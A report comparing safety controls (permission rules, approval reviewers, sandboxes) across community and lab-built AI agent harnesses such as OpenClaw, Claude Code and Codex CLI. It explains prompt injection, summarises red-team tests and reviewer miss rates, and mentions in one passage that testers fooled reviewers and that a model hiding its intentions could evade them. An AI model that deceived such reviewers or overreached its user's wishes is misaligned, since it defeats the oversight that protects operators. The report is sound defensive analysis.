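# Safety practices in community agent frameworks built on commercial AI models

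## Agent harnesses and the parties behind them

An AI agent is a language model combined with a program, called a harness, that lets it act, for example by opening files, running commands or sending emails. The model itself only generates text. The harness sends it a request and a list of available tools, carries out any tool call the model returns, sends back the result, and repeats this until the model gives a final answer. Companies that develop models publish their own harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Volunteers, small companies and foundations publish others, such as OpenClaw, Hermes and OpenCode, which can run on the same commercial models.

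An agent with access to somebody's mailbox and command line can leak or destroy what it finds there. Training may make a model more careful, but the firm limits (which commands the agent may run, which files it cannot access, where passwords are kept) come from the harness and the machine it runs on. In a community harness, the people who set those limits had no part in making the model.

### What a harness consists of

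Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, define an agent as a model plus a harness, and count as harness everything except the model. They divide it into seven parts:

- the loop that alternates between model and tools;
- the connection to the provider, the company that sells access to the model;
- the tools;
- memory and context, meaning what the model gets to see of earlier work;
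- safety and permissions;
- orchestration, the starting and coordinating of further agents;
- extensibility, through which users add capabilities.

People often call agent harnesses "agent frameworks." Strictly, a framework is a library that a developer imports to build an agent, while a harness is a finished program that a person uses directly.

Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness from Princeton and Stanford, covers all seven parts of a harness in roughly 100 lines of code, while Codex CLI runs to about 1.1 million. Mini-SWE-Agent has one tool, and its only safety measures are caps on cost and steps. Its reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real programming problems, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. Most of the extra code in the large harnesses serves safety, convenience and extensibility. A harness can therefore do its tasks well with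 almost no protection, so an operator (the person or organisation that installs and configures it) cannot judge its safety from its performance.

### One message through OpenClaw

An operator might ask OpenClaw, over Telegram, which files in a project folder changed this week. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes the components that such a message passed through in the spring of 2026.

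A message first reaches a channel adapter, which is code written for one messaging service. The adapter checks the sender against a list of permitted accounts, identifies the conversation and passes the message to the gateway. The gateway is a single process that runs all the time. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, it holds the connections to every messaging service and, by default, listens only on the machine's own internal address. Other devices can connect to it as "nodes" once someone has approved them, and a connected phone may give the agent access to its camera, location or screen recordings.

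The gateway queues the message and passes it to the agent runtime, which contains the loop. The runtime combines standing instructions, the text of any loaded skills, the earlier conversation and the new question into a prompt, and sends it to the provider. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with code, for doing a task.

The model responds with a tool call, in this case a shell command that lists recently changed files. The runtime reads files and fetches web pages itself, but it sends shell commands back to the gateway, which forwards them to a privileged process on the user's machine. That process compares the command with a list of allowed ones, checks whether a person has approved it, and runs it. If the operator has set up a container, a sealed-off environment with its own view of the file system, the command can run inside it. Otherwise the command runs directly on the machine,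 with full access to files and other programs. The output returns to the model, which may call more tools or write its answer. The gateway passes the answer to the Telegram adapter, which delivers it.

With a commercial model, the list of files has by then left the machine twice, once to the provider and once to Telegram.

### Who controls each step

The provider decides how the model behaves and receives everything in the prompt. Local privacy settings do not change this. OpenClaw has an incognito mode that keeps a conversation out of the normal records on disk, but the provider still gets every message, as *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out.

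The harness's maintainers write the gateway and the checks, choose the default settings and decide when to release fixes. Skill authors influence the agent through its prompt. OpenClaw's public registry, ClawHub, distributes third-party skills, and Suwansathit and colleagues found that the runtime gives a loaded skill's instructions the same level of trust as the operator's.

Hosting companies offer to run the harness for people who would rather not install anything. The host then controls the machine that holds the customer's files and passwords. AI.com made an early offer of this kind, and its founder promised a secure OpenClaw that needed no technical skill. When Willison (2026) looked at the site in February, visitors could only reserve a name.

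The operator has the most choice, deciding which provider to use, which accounts to connect, which skills to load, and which actions the agent may take without asking for approval. The last group is outsiders whose data the agent handles, such as people who have emailed the operator. They have no say in these choices and usually do not know that an agent is reading their messages.

The operator of a community harness has to rely on both the model provider and the harness's maintainers, who are separate parties, whereas in a lab-built harness one company fills both roles.

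### The security terms

Outsiders can still influence an agent by writing text that it will read. A model receives the operator's request, the skill instructions and the body of a stranger's email as one run of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other text. Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that the model treats as an instruction. An attacker who uses it does not need to break into anything. Suwansathit and colleagues stress that the harness then receives an ordinary tool call and has no basis for distinguishing it from one the operator wanted.

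Attackers often want a secret, such as a password, a login token or an API key (a code that identifies a paying customer to an online service). Anyone who has a copy can generally act as its owner until someone cancels it. An agent needs several secrets to work, at least one for the provider and one for each connected account.

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, and the operating system, a container or a virtual machine enforces the limit. A permission rule, by contrast, allows an action, refuses it or requires approval before it starts. If a harmful command gets past the rules, the sandbox still limits the damage.

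Whether an event counts as a security failure depends on the system's trust boundary, within which everyone has the same access. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, set that boundary in a post on the project's blog, describing OpenClaw as a tool for one trusted person per agent. Anyone else the operator allows to talk to the agent shares its tools. By this standard, a colleague in a shared chat who gets the agent to read out a private file has used the software as designed, but a stranger who gets past the list of permitted senders has found a flaw.

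Maintainers have an established routine for disclosing flaws. They publish a security advisory that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. Many advisories carry a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. A severity score, usually on the 0-to-10 CVSS scale, reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much harm would follow. Scores from 7 count as high and from 9 as critical. The score does not measure how many people the flaw has hurt.

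Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. The gateway's connection layer accounted for 121 of them, including 7 rated critical and 47 rated high, and the channel adapters accounted for another 119. So about half concerned the parts that control who can message the agent, which run before any model is called.

### The systems compared

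The comparison covers six community harnesses and four lab-built ones. Barbaste and colleagues studied these ten and an eleventh, Mini-SWE-Agent. The table follows their descriptions as of July 2026.

| Harness | Maker | Character | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Foundation and volunteers | Personal assistant reached through more than 20 messaging services; passes coding work to other agents | Open |
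| Hermes | Nous Research | Personal assistant with full coding tools; writes and improves its own skills | Open |
| OpenCode | Anomaly | Coding agent split into a server and several clients | Open |
| Pi | earendil-works | Coding agent with a deliberately small core | Open |
| OpenHands | OpenHands | Coding agent and toolkit; can run rival harnesses | Open |
| Aider | Paul Gauthier and community | Early coding agent, now in maintenance | Open |
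| Claude Code | Anthropic | Coding agent | Not published |
| Codex CLI | OpenAI | Coding agent | Open |
| Gemini CLI | Google | Coding agent | Open, with a closed successor |
| Mistral Vibe | Mistral AI | Coding agent | Open |

Their study is the broadest available account of how these harnesses work inside, and much of the comparison relies on it. The researchers read roughly four million lines of source code, fixed to particular versions, and described each harness under the same seven headings. For eight of the harnesses, they also had copies from April, which they could use to see what had changed in three months. They found that the harnesses differed more on safety than on any other heading.

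The study compares eleven harnesses without ranking them. The researchers did not run the harnesses on a common set of tasks or attack them, so the study can establish that a protection exists in the code but not how well it works. The evidence is weakest for Claude Code, because Anthropic has not published the source and the researchers worked from a snapshot that had circulated since March 2026, while the product kept changing. They warn that lists of features go out of date within weeks. Individual entries should also be read with care. The overview lists no sandbox for OpenClaw, although Suwansathit and colleagues describe one that operators can use, based on Docker, a common container program. The researchers read a version of OpenClaw that came out before the large 2.0 release.

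### OpenClaw from hobby project to foundation

Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, made a trademark complaint, and Steinberger changed the name to Moltbot on January 27 and to OpenClaw three days later. By March 2 the project had 247,000 stars on GitHub, where most open-source developers share code and users star projects to bookmark them. The project also drew the attention of security researchers, but Suwansathit and colleagues judge that it had no mature process for handling their reports at the time.

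In mid-February Steinberger announced on his blog, steipete, that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would pass to a foundation. He wrote that turning OpenClaw into a large company did not excite him, and that OpenAI already sponsored the project.

The OpenClaw foundation presented itself in July 2026 as an American non-profit with ten named full-time staff. In its launch post, it lists the University of Michigan as its largest donor and OpenAI as another major one. It promises to keep the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. Steinberger still makes the decisions, "especially the technical ones". The foundation also reports 4.5 million new "claws" a week, without explaining what counts as one.

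Version 2.0 followed on August 30 and added shared sessions, user roles and new security controls. *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) describes the release as a shift from single users towards teams and companies, and reports that public excitement had cooled considerably since its peak in March. That shift fits poorly with the rule of one trusted person per agent, and the developers cautioned that the sharing controls are not a security boundary. Later releases include OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), which added full backups among other changes.

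### How far community and lab overlap

OpenAI is a provider, the maker of a competing harness, a donor to the OpenClaw Foundation and the employer of Steinberger, who directs OpenClaw. It also supplies the project with computing for its models and with Codex Security, a tool that looks for flaws in code. At OpenAI, Steinberger leads a team called Claw Labs, which works on improvements for both OpenAI and OpenClaw. He has answered doubts about OpenClaw's independence by saying that OpenAI hired him, not the project. The foundation points to OpenAI's commitment to keep OpenClaw open and independent. If OpenAI broke that commitment, the MIT licence would still allow others to continue developing the existing code, but they would have to find their own maintainers and money.

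Other large companies also support OpenClaw. NVIDIA contributed engineering time to security and built NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw together with a secure runtime. Tencent pays full-time maintainers who work on security and on ClawHub, and has set up a direct line for exchanging vulnerability reports. *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future* (Watt, 2026) announced that company's support in September. Paid staff at technology firms thus do much of the security work on OpenClaw, the best-known community harness. Smaller projects such as Pi or Aider may not have similar support.

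Community and lab software also overlap. An operator can install Codex as the harness inside OpenClaw when using OpenAI's models, and OpenHands can similarly run Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI. In November 2026, OpenAI described how it runs persistent agents like OpenClaw within the company, using Codex's sandbox among other controls. In such arrangements, the protection comes from both community and lab code, and the product's name reveals little about which checks apply.

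Open source doesn't separate community harnesses from those of model companies either, since OpenAI and Mistral AI develop theirs in public. Google did the same with Gemini CLI, then announced a closed successor, Antigravity CLI, and ended Gemini CLI service for consumers in June 2026. Outside researchers can inspect OpenAI's Codex CLI as freely as OpenCode, but to study Claude Code they depend on a leaked copy and on observing how the program behaves.

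Labs can still adapt their own harnesses to new models faster than community maintainers can. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenAI delivers Codex CLI's prompts and some of its tool settings from its own servers, so it can adjust them on the day a new model comes out without anyone installing an update. When a new model behaves differently inside a community harness, the maintainers have to notice the difference, write the change and wait for each operator to install it.

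## Permission rules and approval prompts

When a model returns a tool call, the harness can apply a permission rule, send the call to an approval reviewer (a second model call that judges the action), show a person an approval prompt, or refuse the call. Most harnesses chain several of these steps. They differ in which actions reach each step and in what happens when nobody answers the prompt.

Written instructions to the model are a weaker control than permission rules. An operator may write "never push to the main branch" in CLAUDE.md, a project file that Claude Code adds to the prompt. The model will usually comply, but the harness does not enforce the instruction. Anthropic notes that Claude Code itself enforces permission rules, while text in the prompt only influences what the model tries to do. In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) says that people most often lose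 control of such an agent because they confuse advice with enforced limits.

### The lab-built harnesses

Barbaste and colleagues describe Claude Code's permission system as three layers: fixed rules, then a reviewer, then a person. The permission mode determines what happens to actions the rules don't cover. Manual mode requires approval for most edits, shell commands and network requests. Another mode allows file changes inside the project without a prompt, and plan mode blocks edits until the user approves a plan. A mode for scripts blocks any action that would otherwise need a prompt, and a mode for isolated machines allows nearly everything. In auto mode, the reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier, replaces most prompts.

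Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode in March as a research preview. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before every file write and shell command. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscriptions in August. According to the November version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan.

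In auto mode, each action goes through a fixed order, and the first step that applies decides:

1. A matching rule settles the matter, with a few exceptions. No allow rule can approve deleting a critical location such as the user's whole home folder.
2. Reads run, as do file edits in the project folder. Claude Code asks before the first read outside that folder, and it sends changes to protected files to the reviewer.
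3. The reviewer judges nearly everything else, mostly shell commands and network requests.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the model receives the reason. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

By default, the reviewer blocks forced pushes, production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage, running downloaded code and sending sensitive data to outside addresses. It also blocks starting another agent with its approvals switched off. Users can lift many of these blocks in conversation, but they have to name the dangerous detail. For example, "You can force-push" has no effect unless the user also names the branch.

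Users can also add limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes until that person withdraws the instruction. But the reviewer finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, so the limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

Codex CLI runs commands in a sandbox and requests approval only when an action would go beyond the sandbox's limits. By default, commands can read files and write inside the project folder but cannot use the network, according to the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Operators make exceptions in rule files written in Starlark, a small language that resembles Python. Each rule gives the opening words of a command and whether to allow it, prompt for approval or forbid it. A rule can also list examples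 of commands that should and should not match it. Codex checks these examples when it loads the file, which can expose a rule that covers more commands than its author intended.

Codex sends approval requests to the user by default. The operator can send them instead to a reviewer, called Guardian in the source code and Auto-review in the documentation. Under its policy, the reviewer allows low-risk and medium-risk actions, refuses critical ones, and allows high-risk ones only if the user has sufficiently authorised them and no rule forbids them. If the review fails, times out or produces an unreadable answer, the action does not run. To limit retries, Codex ends the current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

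Gemini CLI had four modes in July 2026. Plan mode allowed only reading. The default mode opened a dialog for tool calls, and the user could approve once, approve always or reject. A third mode approved file edits automatically but still prompted for approval of shell commands. The last, YOLO ("you only live once"), approved everything, and Google intended it for scripts.

Mistral Vibe has no reviewer. It approves a short list of read-only commands automatically and always asks before writing to files that typically hold secrets.

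### The community harnesses

OpenClaw runs shell commands on the gateway's machine, and on paired devices, without asking anyone. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* gives this as the current default and describes five modes for operators who want something else:

- "deny" blocks all commands;
- "allowlist" runs listed commands and refuses the rest;
- "ask" puts the rest to a person;
- "auto" puts the rest to a reviewer first;
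- "full", the default, runs everything without ordinary prompts.

The default may once have been stricter, since an April copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026) describes prompt-free commands as "now the default". Other settings narrow this default in some cases. In March, release 2026.3.2 limited new installations to messaging tools, with no shell, and users objected, according to CoClaw, a site that follows the project. An installation that still has only those tools cannot run commands, whatever the approval mode permits. If OpenClaw creates a separate working copy of a repository for a session, that session starts with a reviewer, and with a person as fallback, according to OpenClaw's *Session permission modes*.

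OpenCode also allows actions by default. Its basic rule permits everything inside the project, but OpenCode asks for approval before the agent reads a .env file, accesses anything outside the project or keeps repeating itself in a loop. When several rules match, the last one applies, so an operator's rule overrides a built-in one. If the rules block a tool entirely, OpenCode omits it from the list of tools it sends the model. It has no reviewer and no list of dangerous commands. Barbaste and colleagues also found a second permission engine in the code, which refuses any action that no rule allows.

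Hermes concentrates on recognising dangerous commands. It undoes common ways of disguising a command, then compares the command with 47 patterns. Commands that match 12 other patterns, for actions such as erasing a disk or shutting down the machine, stay blocked even when the operator has turned prompts off. Hermes reads that setting only at startup, so a malicious skill cannot change it later. Claude Code has a similar safeguard, a prompt before the most destructive deletions, but a user who bypasses permissions can turn that off too. When Hermes runs commands in a container, it skips the 47 patterns unless the container can access folders on the host machine.

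Pi has almost no permission checks. Its tools run with all the permissions of the person who started it, and according to its documentation, a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Its one built-in check is that it loads extensions, skills and settings from a project only if the user trusts the folder. People who want approval prompts can add them through an extension, and Pi supplies an example of about 80 lines. False assurance is a real danger, but Pi's approach protects only people who read the documentation and then build or install their own safeguards.

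OpenHands rates the risk of each action in several ways. The model rates its own actions, an outside service can rate them too, and two ordinary programs look for known dangerous patterns. OpenHands uses the highest rating and treats a failed analyser as a high-risk rating. A separate policy then determines whether a person must approve every action, only risky ones, or none. The model's own rating is the weakest part of this arrangement because, unlike the pattern programs' ratings, it may be changed by the same injected instruction that changes what the model does.

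Aider can ask for confirmation, but it makes no automatic assessment of risk.

### One task under the defaults

Suppose an agent tidying up a software project tries to read the .env file, delete a folder inside the project and push the result to a remote repository. A .env file often holds passwords and API keys, and a push uploads changes to a copy that other people may use.

| Harness and setting | Read .env | Delete the folder | Push | Documented |
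|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode (default) | Runs | Reviewer decides | Reviewer decides | November 2026 |
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Runs | Asks | Asks | November 2026 |
| Codex CLI | Runs | Runs | Asks | May 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Unclear | Asks | Asks | July 2026 |
| OpenClaw, shell enabled | Runs | Runs | Runs | After August 2026 |
| OpenCode | Asks | Runs | Runs | July 2026 |
| Hermes | Unclear | Asks if a pattern matches | Asks if a pattern matches | July 2026 |
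| Pi | Runs | Runs | Runs | July 2026 |
| OpenHands | Depends on policy | Depends on policy | Depends on policy | July 2026 |

The July entries come from Barbaste and colleagues, and those defaults may have changed since. They do not say clearly whether Gemini CLI's default mode exempts simple reads from the dialog. They describe in detail how Hermes handles commands, but not how it handles ordinary file reading.

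In auto mode, Claude Code checks for uncommitted changes before running a command that could destroy them, and shows the reviewer what it found. The reviewer's rules block irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, so the reviewer would probably stop the agent from deleting an old source folder but let it delete one it had just created. The reviewer allows ordinary pushes to the project's own repository, even to the main branch, but blocks pushes that carry secrets to a public repository.

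Codex lets the deletion run because the folder is inside the area where commands may write. But it keeps the project's .git folder read-only, so files the user had already committed can be restored from the project's history. The push needs the network, so Codex has to ask for approval.

OpenCode does the opposite. It asks for approval before reading the .env file but lets the agent delete the folder and push without asking. When OpenCode runs unattended, it rejects every action that would need approval instead of waiting for an answer. In this example, it would refuse to read the .env file but still delete the folder and push. Refusing when nobody can answer is a safe policy, but it covers only the actions that the rules send for approval.

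Claude Code's unattended runs start in Manual mode, so it would refuse both the deletion and the push unless the operator had already allowed them. OpenClaw also refuses by default when it needs approval and can't reach anyone, but in its default mode ordinary commands never need approval.

### How much one approval covers

Approval prompts usually include an option to allow the same action in future, but harnesses differ in what they count as the same action. OpenCode lists about 130 commands and how many opening words identify an action for each. For Git it uses two words, so a user who chooses to always allow a commit allows all future commits, but not pushes. OpenClaw saves the exact command with its arguments and applies the approval only in the folder where the user gave it. This is safer but leads to more prompts.

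Approval also has to apply to the exact command that runs. OpenClaw records the command, the working folder and, where it can identify one, the script file involved. If any of these changes between the approval and the run, OpenClaw refuses to run the command. It describes the file check as best-effort, because a script can load other files that the harness has not identified.

Rules that operators write for themselves can be much broader. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python". A Python program can do almost anything the user can, so such a rule largely removes the need for approval. One configuration file always allowed the agent to start a second Codex with its protections off. To avoid this problem, Claude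 Code suspends very broad allow rules when it enters auto mode and restores them afterwards.

A rule that names a tool can mislead in a similar way. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* explains that denying an agent the file-writing tool does not make it read-only if it can still use the shell, because shell commands can also write files.

### What an approval reviewer sees

A reviewer needs enough context to tell whether the user wanted an action. But the reviewer is also a language model, so the more it reads, the more chances an attacker has to influence it through prompt injection.

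When Claude Code sends its own requests to the reviewer, it includes the user's messages, the project instructions and most of the agent's earlier tool calls. It removes the results of those calls, so hostile text in a web page or file cannot reach the reviewer directly. A separate check scans incoming results for suspicious content. OpenAI's Codex gives its reviewer a shortened conversation that includes relevant tool outputs, but withholds the main agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also make read-only checks. It can therefore examine the evidence behind a request, but may also read an attacker's text.

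OpenClaw's optional reviewer receives the least information. OpenClaw's blog post *Safer Than YOLO* says the reviewer is given the command and its arguments, the working folder, the names of environment variables, the machine, and an analysis of the command's structure. If the command contains text meant to instruct the reviewer, OpenClaw refers the decision to a person. With so little context, the reviewer may have trouble telling when the user actually requested a dangerous-looking command. In the blog post, the reviewer could approve only low-risk actions. According to OpenClaw's current *Permission modes*, it can also approve medium-risk ones, for one run at a time, and OpenClaw brings in a person after three refusals in a row on the gateway.

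Hermes's optional reviewer has the simplest task, returning little more than "approve", "deny" or "escalate". According to comments in its code, the idea came from Codex.

A reviewer also takes time and, on some plans, costs money. It may send data to another provider too. For example, OpenClaw lets an operator keep the main agent on a local model and use a commercial model for reviews, but the text of the reviewed commands then leaves the machine.

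### How often people and reviewers miss a dangerous action

Anthropic has published the most direct evidence on approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after approving many of them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful person would also approve. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, according to hyrax.dev's summary of Anthropic's data, so they appear to read plans but approve commands without reading them.

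Anthropic also tested whether people catch dangerous commands by placing one among the routine prompts of a coding session for each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat.

The human figure may be somewhat low, because Anthropic sells the product that did better and paid testers have less to lose than people working on their own files, but the gap is too large for these factors to explain easily. The reviewer also let 116 dangerous commands through.

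In Anthropic's earlier tests, as reported in besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real requests from inside the company. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Because the last sample is so small, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

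Trębacz and colleagues give comparable figures for Codex. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, users would have seen 720 prompts.

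The reviewer's ability to catch dangerous actions was tested mainly on artificial cases. It refused 90.3% of actions in which the agent overreached, and 99.3% of those in which an injected instruction tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. Adding destructive deletions and data tampering to the injection tests lowered the rate to 90.2%, although the testers considered many of the extra misses too minor to matter. These rates cannot be used to rank Codex against Claude Code, because the companies used different test cases.

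OpenAI's testers also misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have refused. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer offers no guarantee and does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request sound innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

### The dispute over OpenClaw's default

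OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes running commands without approval prompts, for one trusted operator, as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself." It advises operators to decide first who can message the agent, then what the agent can reach, and to assume that anyone may manipulate the model. On this view, approval prompts prevent accidents but do not contain an attacker, so operators who need containment should use a sandbox or a separate machine.

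Steinberger has also complained that some tests make OpenClaw look worse than it is. In February, the paper *Agents of Chaos* reported on two weeks in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents. Steinberger objected on OpenClaw's blog that the researchers had given the agents administrator rights, disabled the guardrails and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. Administrator rights are not the normal setup, but according to *Exec approvals*, part of the documentation shipped with a May release, OpenClaw runs commands without approval by default unless the operator sets stricter rules.

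The argument against the default is that it mainly affects newcomers, who are least able to judge it. An expert can choose any of the five modes, but a newcomer may never learn that they exist and will keep whatever the installer set. If commands run without a permission check, the newcomer's protection depends on whether the model refuses to run harmful ones.

In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw against 47 attack scenarios with six different models. It withstood between 17% and 83% of them, depending on the model. The researchers then added a gate with a list of safe commands, 35 risk patterns, a model that judged intent, and mandatory human approval for high-risk actions. With the gate, the lowest rate rose only to 19% and the highest to 92%. The worst category was escaping the sandbox, with an average defence rate of 17%. The sandbox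 in those tests was a designated folder, and the baseline setup logged attempts to leave it without blocking them, so the figure does not apply to a container.

Others have shipped the same software with stricter defaults. According to Kilo's *Exec Approvals*, the documentation for a hosted OpenClaw service, its agents cannot run any host command until the customer lists the ones to allow. The drawback, as the reaction to OpenClaw's messaging-only release showed, is that many people install OpenClaw precisely because it can act on their machine.

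The evidence on approval fatigue complicates both positions. If people catch about one dangerous command in seven, asking about every command would annoy newcomers without protecting them much, and some would switch the prompts off. But leaving the reviewer off is also hard to justify, since the published tests suggest that it catches far more than a tired person does. OpenClaw's maintainers partly agree, conceding that running without prompts is too blunt to be the only good option for everyday use. Newcomers currently get neither the prompts nor the reviewer, though the maintainers say they may make auto mode the default for more users if it proves useful.

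### Running a lab-built harness inside OpenClaw

When Codex runs as the harness inside OpenClaw, its own sandbox and reviewer, Guardian, can govern the agent's work, but the operator has to choose the right mode. In "auto" mode, OpenClaw typically configures Codex to write only in the project folder and to request approval from Guardian before doing anything more. This overrides any looser Codex settings the operator has left in place, provided that the local Codex requirements permit the reviewed setup. In "deny" and "allowlist" modes, OpenClaw blocks Codex from running local commands. The "full" mode is meant for operators who want no approvals, but it is also the general default for host commands, so installing Codex does not guarantee that Guardian reviews anything.

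OpenClaw starts Claude Code in Manual mode and answers its permission requests according to OpenClaw's own policy. According to OpenClaw, this policy controls approvals whether it is strict or allows everything. Under the default policy, risky commands run without review, although an operator who knows Claude Code from the terminal might expect Anthropic's reviewer to check each one.

OpenClaw can start other harnesses through a plugin called ACPX, which has its own permission settings. These sessions have no terminal to show an approval prompt, so the operator decides in advance whether to approve only reads, approve everything or refuse every request. A second setting determines whether a session that would need a prompt stops or continues without the action. Loosening either the ACPX settings or OpenClaw's rules for host commands does not loosen the other, so an operator who combines harnesses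 has to check both.

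## Sandboxes

A sandbox limits the damage when permission rules, reviewers or people let a harmful command through. Suppose an operator approves a Python script that appears to tidy up a project, but the script also deletes files elsewhere on the machine and uploads a private key. If the sandbox allows writing only in the project folder and blocks the network, both the deletion and the upload fail. The script can still ruin the project, because the agent needs write access there to do its work.

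Soldani treats permission rules and sandboxing as separate layers, but they can depend on each other. In Codex CLI, approval lets a command go beyond the sandbox, so a mistaken approval removes the sandbox's protection for that command. Claude Code can keep an approved command inside its sandbox, though the model may also request permission to run a command outside it.

### Forms of isolation

The lightest sandboxes use limits built into the operating system. On Linux, Bubblewrap starts a command with a restricted view of the machine's files, processes and network. macOS has a comparable mechanism called Seatbelt, and on Windows a harness can start the command with reduced rights. The command still works on the operator's real files, which suits coding. But these sandboxes often restrict writing more than reading, so a command may be able to read private files. The command also shares the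 kernel, the core of the operating system, with every other program, so it could escape the sandbox through a flaw in the kernel.

A container also shares the kernel, but it gives the command its own file system, which doesn't include the operator's files unless someone shares a folder with the container. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* warns that shared folders bypass this separation. OpenClaw blocks sharing of some locations, including system folders, folders that commonly hold login keys, and the socket through which programs control Docker.

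A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a hostile command must get through one more barrier. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) describes a hosted version, in which Docker runs coding agents in small virtual machines on its own infrastructure. This protects the operator's laptop well but puts the project files on another company's computers.

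What the operator puts inside the virtual machine also matters. OpenClaw points out that putting a whole harness in one protects the host but does not separate the harness's parts from each other. The agent loop, messaging accounts, passwords and shell are still together. A hostile command could therefore reach the tokens the agent uses to log in, even though it could not reach personal files on the host.

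Operators can also have OpenClaw run shell commands and file tools on a separate machine over SSH, the standard protocol for remote login. OpenClaw copies the workspace there once and does not automatically copy changes back. The operator's setup of the second machine determines whether those commands can use the network. If the machine shares a home or office network with other devices, a hostile command may still be able to contact them.

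None of these arrangements limits what an agent does through accounts it is allowed to use, so a sandboxed agent with email access can still send the wrong email.

### What each harness provides

The table follows Barbaste and colleagues as of July 2026, with two exceptions. The entries for Claude Code and OpenClaw come from those projects' documentation, and the Codex default comes from OpenAI's documentation.

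| Harness | Isolation available | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Operating-system limits on Linux, macOS and Windows | On |
| Gemini CLI | Operating-system limits on all three; containers on Linux | Unclear |
| Claude Code | Operating-system limits on macOS and Linux | Off |
| Mistral Vibe | None | None |
| OpenHands | Containers, remote machines, cloud workspaces | Depends on the workspace |
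| OpenClaw | Docker containers, a remote machine, OpenShell | Off |
| Hermes | Containers, remote machines, cloud services | Depends on the backend |
| OpenCode | None | None |
| Pi | None built in; available through extensions | None |
| Aider | None | None |

Barbaste and colleagues consider Codex's sandbox the most serious investment of the group. OpenAI ships Codex with its own copy of Bubblewrap, so Linux users do not depend on the version their system has. Codex keeps the .git folder and its own settings folder, .codex, read-only even when they are inside an area where commands may write. If .codex were writable, a command could change the rules for later commands without leaving the sandbox. When a Codex agent starts another agent, the new agent inherits its sandbox.

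Gemini CLI covers the same three operating systems with less code, because it relies more on tools that the operating system already provides. Its sandbox policy varies with the permission mode, so plan mode can have tighter limits on files and network addresses than a mode for editing. Before running a command, Gemini CLI also removes environment variables that look like secrets. (Environment variables are named values that a program passes to the programs it starts, and developers often keep API keys in them.)

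Claude Code's sandbox is narrower, covering only shell commands and the processes they start, and it is off by default, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. On Windows, it works only inside WSL2, a Linux environment that runs under Windows, and commands run directly on Windows are not sandboxed.

Once the user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. They can reach the network only through a program on the user's machine that checks each address against a list. The list starts empty, and the permission mode determines what happens to addresses not on it. By default, commands can still read most of the machine, including the folders where SSH keys and Amazon cloud credentials are usually kept, and they inherit Claude Code's environment variables along with any secrets in them.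 Separate settings can restrict what commands read and which variables they inherit.

Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox, and only permission rules restrict them. If a user blocks a folder in the sandbox settings, shell commands cannot read it, but the Read tool still can. The sandbox's list of allowed addresses does not restrict the tool that fetches web pages. Hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) and local tool servers the user has connected also run with the user's full access.

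### OpenClaw and the other community harnesses

OpenClaw's sandbox covers more of the agent's tools than Claude Code's does. As documented in May 2026, it covers file reading and editing as well as shell commands, and optionally a browser. Its Docker containers have no network connection by default, cannot access the agent's normal workspace, and do not inherit environment variables from the host.

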